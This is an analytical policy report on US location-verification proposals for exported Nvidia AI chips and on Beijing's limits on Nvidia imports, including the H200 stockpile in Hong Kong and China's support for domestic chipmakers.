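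If a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, as its exporter declared, a server across the strait in Singapore should get a reply from it within a few milliseconds. If a smuggler has taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply must take at least 26 milliseconds. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the server, so using several servers narrows the location to the area where the circles overlap. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to identify the city but not the building.

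The exchange carries only a random number and a signature, so to disable a chip remotely, a manufacturer would have to add something else, such as firmware that runs only while the chip holds a valid licence and a server that can refuse to renew it. A government could use location checks to decide which licences to renew, and this is the strongest reason for a Chinese buyer to see tracking as a step towards remote shutdown. The buyer would still be objecting to a future combination of the two functions, and an engineer could establish whether a given chip had the licensing firmware.

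Location checks also have gaps. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, although investigators would then have reason to suspect a problem. Someone who extracts the chip's secret key could answer the checks from a permitted location. A chip that stays in Malaysia passes even if all its users are in China, so BIS needed a separate rule on remote access.

CSET published an assessment in October 2026 that accounts for these limits and still favours the method. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. His team compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or ping. Only physical inspections and pings met the team's requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which inspections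 caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

### Nvidia's own location software

Within months of the summons, Nvidia had written software that could do much of this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that installation would be optional and that the software would first support location checks on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H20's. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses signal delay and data from the servers to judge whether chips are where they should be. It also monitors the chips'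 health and checks cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the software is free and open source, so customers can inspect the published code.

The CAC's statement that tracking technology was mature therefore looks reasonable in hindsight, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. Foster's later account also supports it. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia privately told him that the tracking requirements in his bill were technically feasible while the industry was opposing it. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill can work, and his account doesn't show that Nvidia had hidden a tracking feature in the H20.

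On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that customers can use the software's records to prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and that Nvidia had tended to oppose tighter controls before the announcement. The announcement came a day before the company's chief executive was due to face Congress over chips that had reached China.

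The new requirement weakens part of Nvidia's August 2025 defence, in which it contrasted backdoors with optional software that users control. The software is no longer optional for these cloud companies, and its records help the US enforce its chip controls. It is still not a backdoor, because Nvidia announced it publicly and customers know they are running it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill behind the CAC's first ground, has changed a good deal since then. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Foster introduced a companion bill in the House. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. It would also have required a study of further mechanisms, including ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired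 chips. Such modification is close to a shutdown function, so Chinese officials had some basis in the bill for connecting tracking with shutdown, although the bill only required a study of the latter.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act, which changed the deadline to one year. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits and ping-based checks would both count, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so an operator could hide smuggled chips before the auditors came. This version weakens the Chinese claim that Congress wants a tracking device inside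 every chip, because the department could satisfy it without altering the chips.

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They also moved to add the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported the Chinese reaction in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Commerce Ministry makes the supply chain objection to almost every US control, and it applies to the limits on equipment at least as well as to location checks. The CAC's complaint a year earlier had concerned the security of Chinese users.

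The last major obstacle in the Senate fell on 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but by 4 December they had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal says the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET judged inventory software, among other methods, not secure enough, so the final law could be less intrusive than Beijing fears, but also less useful than its sponsors hope. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United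 States should be tagged".

The March text covers chips exported to any foreign country, so it would apply to H200s sold to China under licence as well as chips that smugglers might divert there. A licensed chip's presence in China would not be evidence of wrongdoing, but its approximate location could help American officials judge whether it had been moved to a military or supercomputing site. With on-site audits, Chinese buyers would not need the software, but inspectors would have to enter Chinese data centres. US officials can make such visits in China only with the Commerce Ministry's cooperation.

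## Limits on Nvidia purchases and the push for domestic chips

After the summons, Beijing limited purchases of Nvidia chips through letters, meetings and instructions to customs agents. It has not published any of these limits as a formal rule, but Nvidia's sales figures broadly support the press reports about them.

### Advice, instruction and exclusion in 2025

On 12 August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security-related work. In some of the notices, the authorities asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips, and whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. Private companies could still buy some H20s, but few did. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter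 to April. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

The CAC was firmer in September. According to the Financial Times, it told ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this less powerful card for China, and some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, although Reuters had found demand weak overall. The instruction came from the security regulator, but the Financial Times also described an assessment of performance. It reported that regulators had called in Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and the chip designer Cambricon to compare their processors with Nvidia's, and had concluded that the Chinese products matched or beat the models that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

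Reuters reported in November on guidance requiring data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide. It covered AMD and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's, so it was much broader than the CAC's complaint about one Nvidia product.

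### How China rations the H200

Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. The same week, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country, and that other officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips. Deliveries did not follow quickly, and in May Kress said that the H200 had earned Nvidia nothing in China and that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

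On 8 July the technology news site The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips. A company must state how many chips it wants and why, and explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, an article in the South China Morning Post. The chips are reportedly for training new models, and officials want companies to give Chinese processors priority for inference, or running trained models. Importing an H200 therefore requires both a US licence for the sale and Chinese approval for entry.

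The quantities are small. The Information reported that the total would probably be below 200,000 chips, although officials had not settled on a number. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell processors, according to The Straits Times. A week after The Information's report, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

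By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, though the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, adds that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow. Regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

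### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Hong Kong cannot supply the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in the city by early November, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them at full power would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

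By then, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and intermediaries had brought small numbers into the mainland. The shortage pushed up prices on the unofficial market, where an eight-card H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November Kress, who was also interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is an obvious possible reason. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) points instead to Nvidia's new management, which it describes as markedly more cautious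 about China than Huang was, though both factors may have contributed.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. That is too little to match the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out at $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Kessler's testimony also makes large sales before mid-July unlikely. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as revenue or the anonymous estimate of the stockpile is too high.

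Chinese companies have meanwhile tried to buy a weaker product in much greater numbers. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report their plans for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that complies with US limits. The ministry also signalled that it might allow purchases, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). A month later Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, at about $11,400 each. Nvidia may not be able to fill even a tenth of these orders. One source quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) said Nvidia could make at most three million cards in 2027 for all customers worldwide, while Chinese customers had ordered over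 six million. Companies may have inflated their orders to get a larger share, so the total probably overstates how many cards they expect to install.

### The domestic alternative

China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first US controls on AI chips. The third round of funding, in May 2024, totaled 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The money goes mainly into factories, equipment and materials.

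Other measures create demand for Chinese chips. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a list of approved suppliers for public bodies. By then, several provinces with large data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, had offered to cut power bills by up to half for operators that used Chinese chips. According to the Financial Times, operators had complained about running costs because Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than the H20 to produce the same output. The subsidy offsets the extra power costs that the purchasing limits had imposed on these companies.

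Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, joins two processors in one package and performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than five times the H20's speed and about four-fifths of the H200's. The regulators' claim that Chinese chips had caught up with Nvidia's export versions was therefore reasonable on raw speed, though the H20 still had faster memory. Huawei also compensates for weaker individual chips by wiring more of them together, which uses more power.

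Training is harder than inference to move to Chinese hardware, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the whole run. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips at the authorities' encouragement. After repeated failures, it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. Beijing's H200 policy also distinguishes between training and inference. Switching is also difficult because most developers have written their programs for Nvidia's tools and must adapt them for Huawei's.

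Production also limits the supply of domestic chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to expose each layer several times with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter constraint, because the US restrictions of December 2024 cut Chinese companies off from the South Korean and American manufacturers that dominate the market. Huawei announced its own high-bandwidth memory in September 2025, but the first chip to use it, the Ascend 950PR, would have a bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes per second, a third of the H200's.

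The most widely cited market shares come from the market research company IDC, whose figures Reuters reported in spring 2026. IDC estimated that Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped for servers in China in 2025, or 41 per cent. Nvidia had 55 per cent and AMD most of the remainder. Among the Chinese companies, Huawei shipped the most, about 812,000 cards, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 265,000.

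Many accounts compare IDC's figure of 55 per cent for Nvidia's market share with an earlier 95 per cent. The earlier figure comes from Huang, who was describing Nvidia's share before the controls and may not have counted the same products as IDC. Huang has also said that Nvidia's share fell to effectively nothing, but he was referring to new sales of its data-centre chips after Beijing's limits took hold. IDC's figure covers all of 2025, including the months when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. Nvidia's share clearly fell, but the size of the fall is less certain than the usual comparison suggests.

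*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already cornered the market. However, the huge orders for the RTX PRO 5500 two months later suggest that companies still wanted Nvidia chips. Chinese chipmakers have gained a protected market but cannot yet meet its demand.

### Security, protection or bargaining

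Chinese officials have given few public reasons for the import limits. When reporters asked about the July easing, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said that China's position had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technology. His remark was about American conduct and does not explain why China keeps out chips that Washington has agreed to sell. According to The Straits Times, Beijing has been worried about both the effect of imports on domestic chipmakers and the cybersecurity of American hardware. Outside analysts suggest that China also wants leverage over Washington.

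Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Reuters after the summons that Nvidia's chips had become dispensable for China and so were easy to use in negotiations. Charlie Chai of the research firm 86Research saw the summons as a largely symbolic response to American moves and did not expect severe measures, because China still needed the chips. When customs blocked the H200 in January 2026, Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group told Reuters that Beijing was testing what larger concessions it could win on US technology controls.

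If bargaining is the main motive, China should tighten the limits before talks and relax them when it gets something in return. The record only partly fits this pattern. The guidance on state-funded data centres became public within a week of the Busan truce, when China would have been expected to relax the limits. The block on the H200 followed an American concession, and the easing in July 2026 followed no known American concession. Secret guidance is also hard to trade away, because the other side cannot easily check that it has ended.

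In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Huawei and other Chinese companies need that memory to build their own accelerators, so the reported request suggests that Beijing was seeking the means to replace Nvidia's chips.

Chinese officials can distrust American chips on security grounds because the chips might contain backdoors or because the supply might stop. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, raised the supply concern in September 2025, when he urged Asian countries to stop building their AI on Nvidia's processors and warned that dependence could prove "lethal". Washington's reversals over H20 sales that year gave good grounds for this concern. It leads to the same policy as the aim of supporting domestic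 chipmakers, even if the American chips have no flaws.

If Beijing feared tampering, it would keep foreign chips out of sensitive work first, and the 2025 guidance fits that. The warnings were strongest for government use, and the outright exclusion applied to data centres built with state money. The preference for H200s in training could also have a security purpose. A company can train a model on machines cut off from the internet, whereas inference usually means serving customers over a network and handling their data. A government might therefore tolerate a suspect chip in a private company's training cluster.

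The reported conditions do not support this explanation. Officials ask applicants why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and press accounts mention no requirement to isolate the H200s or open their firmware to inspection. The timing is stronger evidence against it, because Beijing relaxed its limits after the grounds the CAC gave in 2025 had become stronger. Beijing began to admit H200s in July 2026, the same month that members of Congress moved to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. Nvidia had also written location software since the summons.

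One possible explanation is that Beijing is protecting domestic chipmakers. It would then block chips that Chinese companies can match and admit better ones only in numbers too small to take away those companies' customers. This fits most of what happened. Regulators rejected the RTX Pro 6000D after comparing it with Chinese products, and they let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence", though he was also defending a policy of selling those chips to China.

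Chinese commentary on the easing is similar. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that China might allow imports of the H200 because domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap in computing power soon. Feng cites other analysts who call the policy a "middle-ground solution" that gives Chinese chipmakers time to develop better products.

Beijing seems willing to slow down China's AI companies to protect its chipmakers. If the Reuters figure is even roughly right, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in Hong Kong while Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. A government that cared only about those companies would have let the chips in. The RTX PRO 5500 fits this explanation less well, because it is a modest card of the kind that Chinese companies can best replace, and Beijing told buyers to drop a similar one in September 2025.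 The most likely reason Beijing was reconsidering a year later is that Chinese factories could not meet demand. The ministry had only asked for purchase plans, but a decision to admit millions of the cards would show that the shortage had come to matter more than protecting chipmakers.
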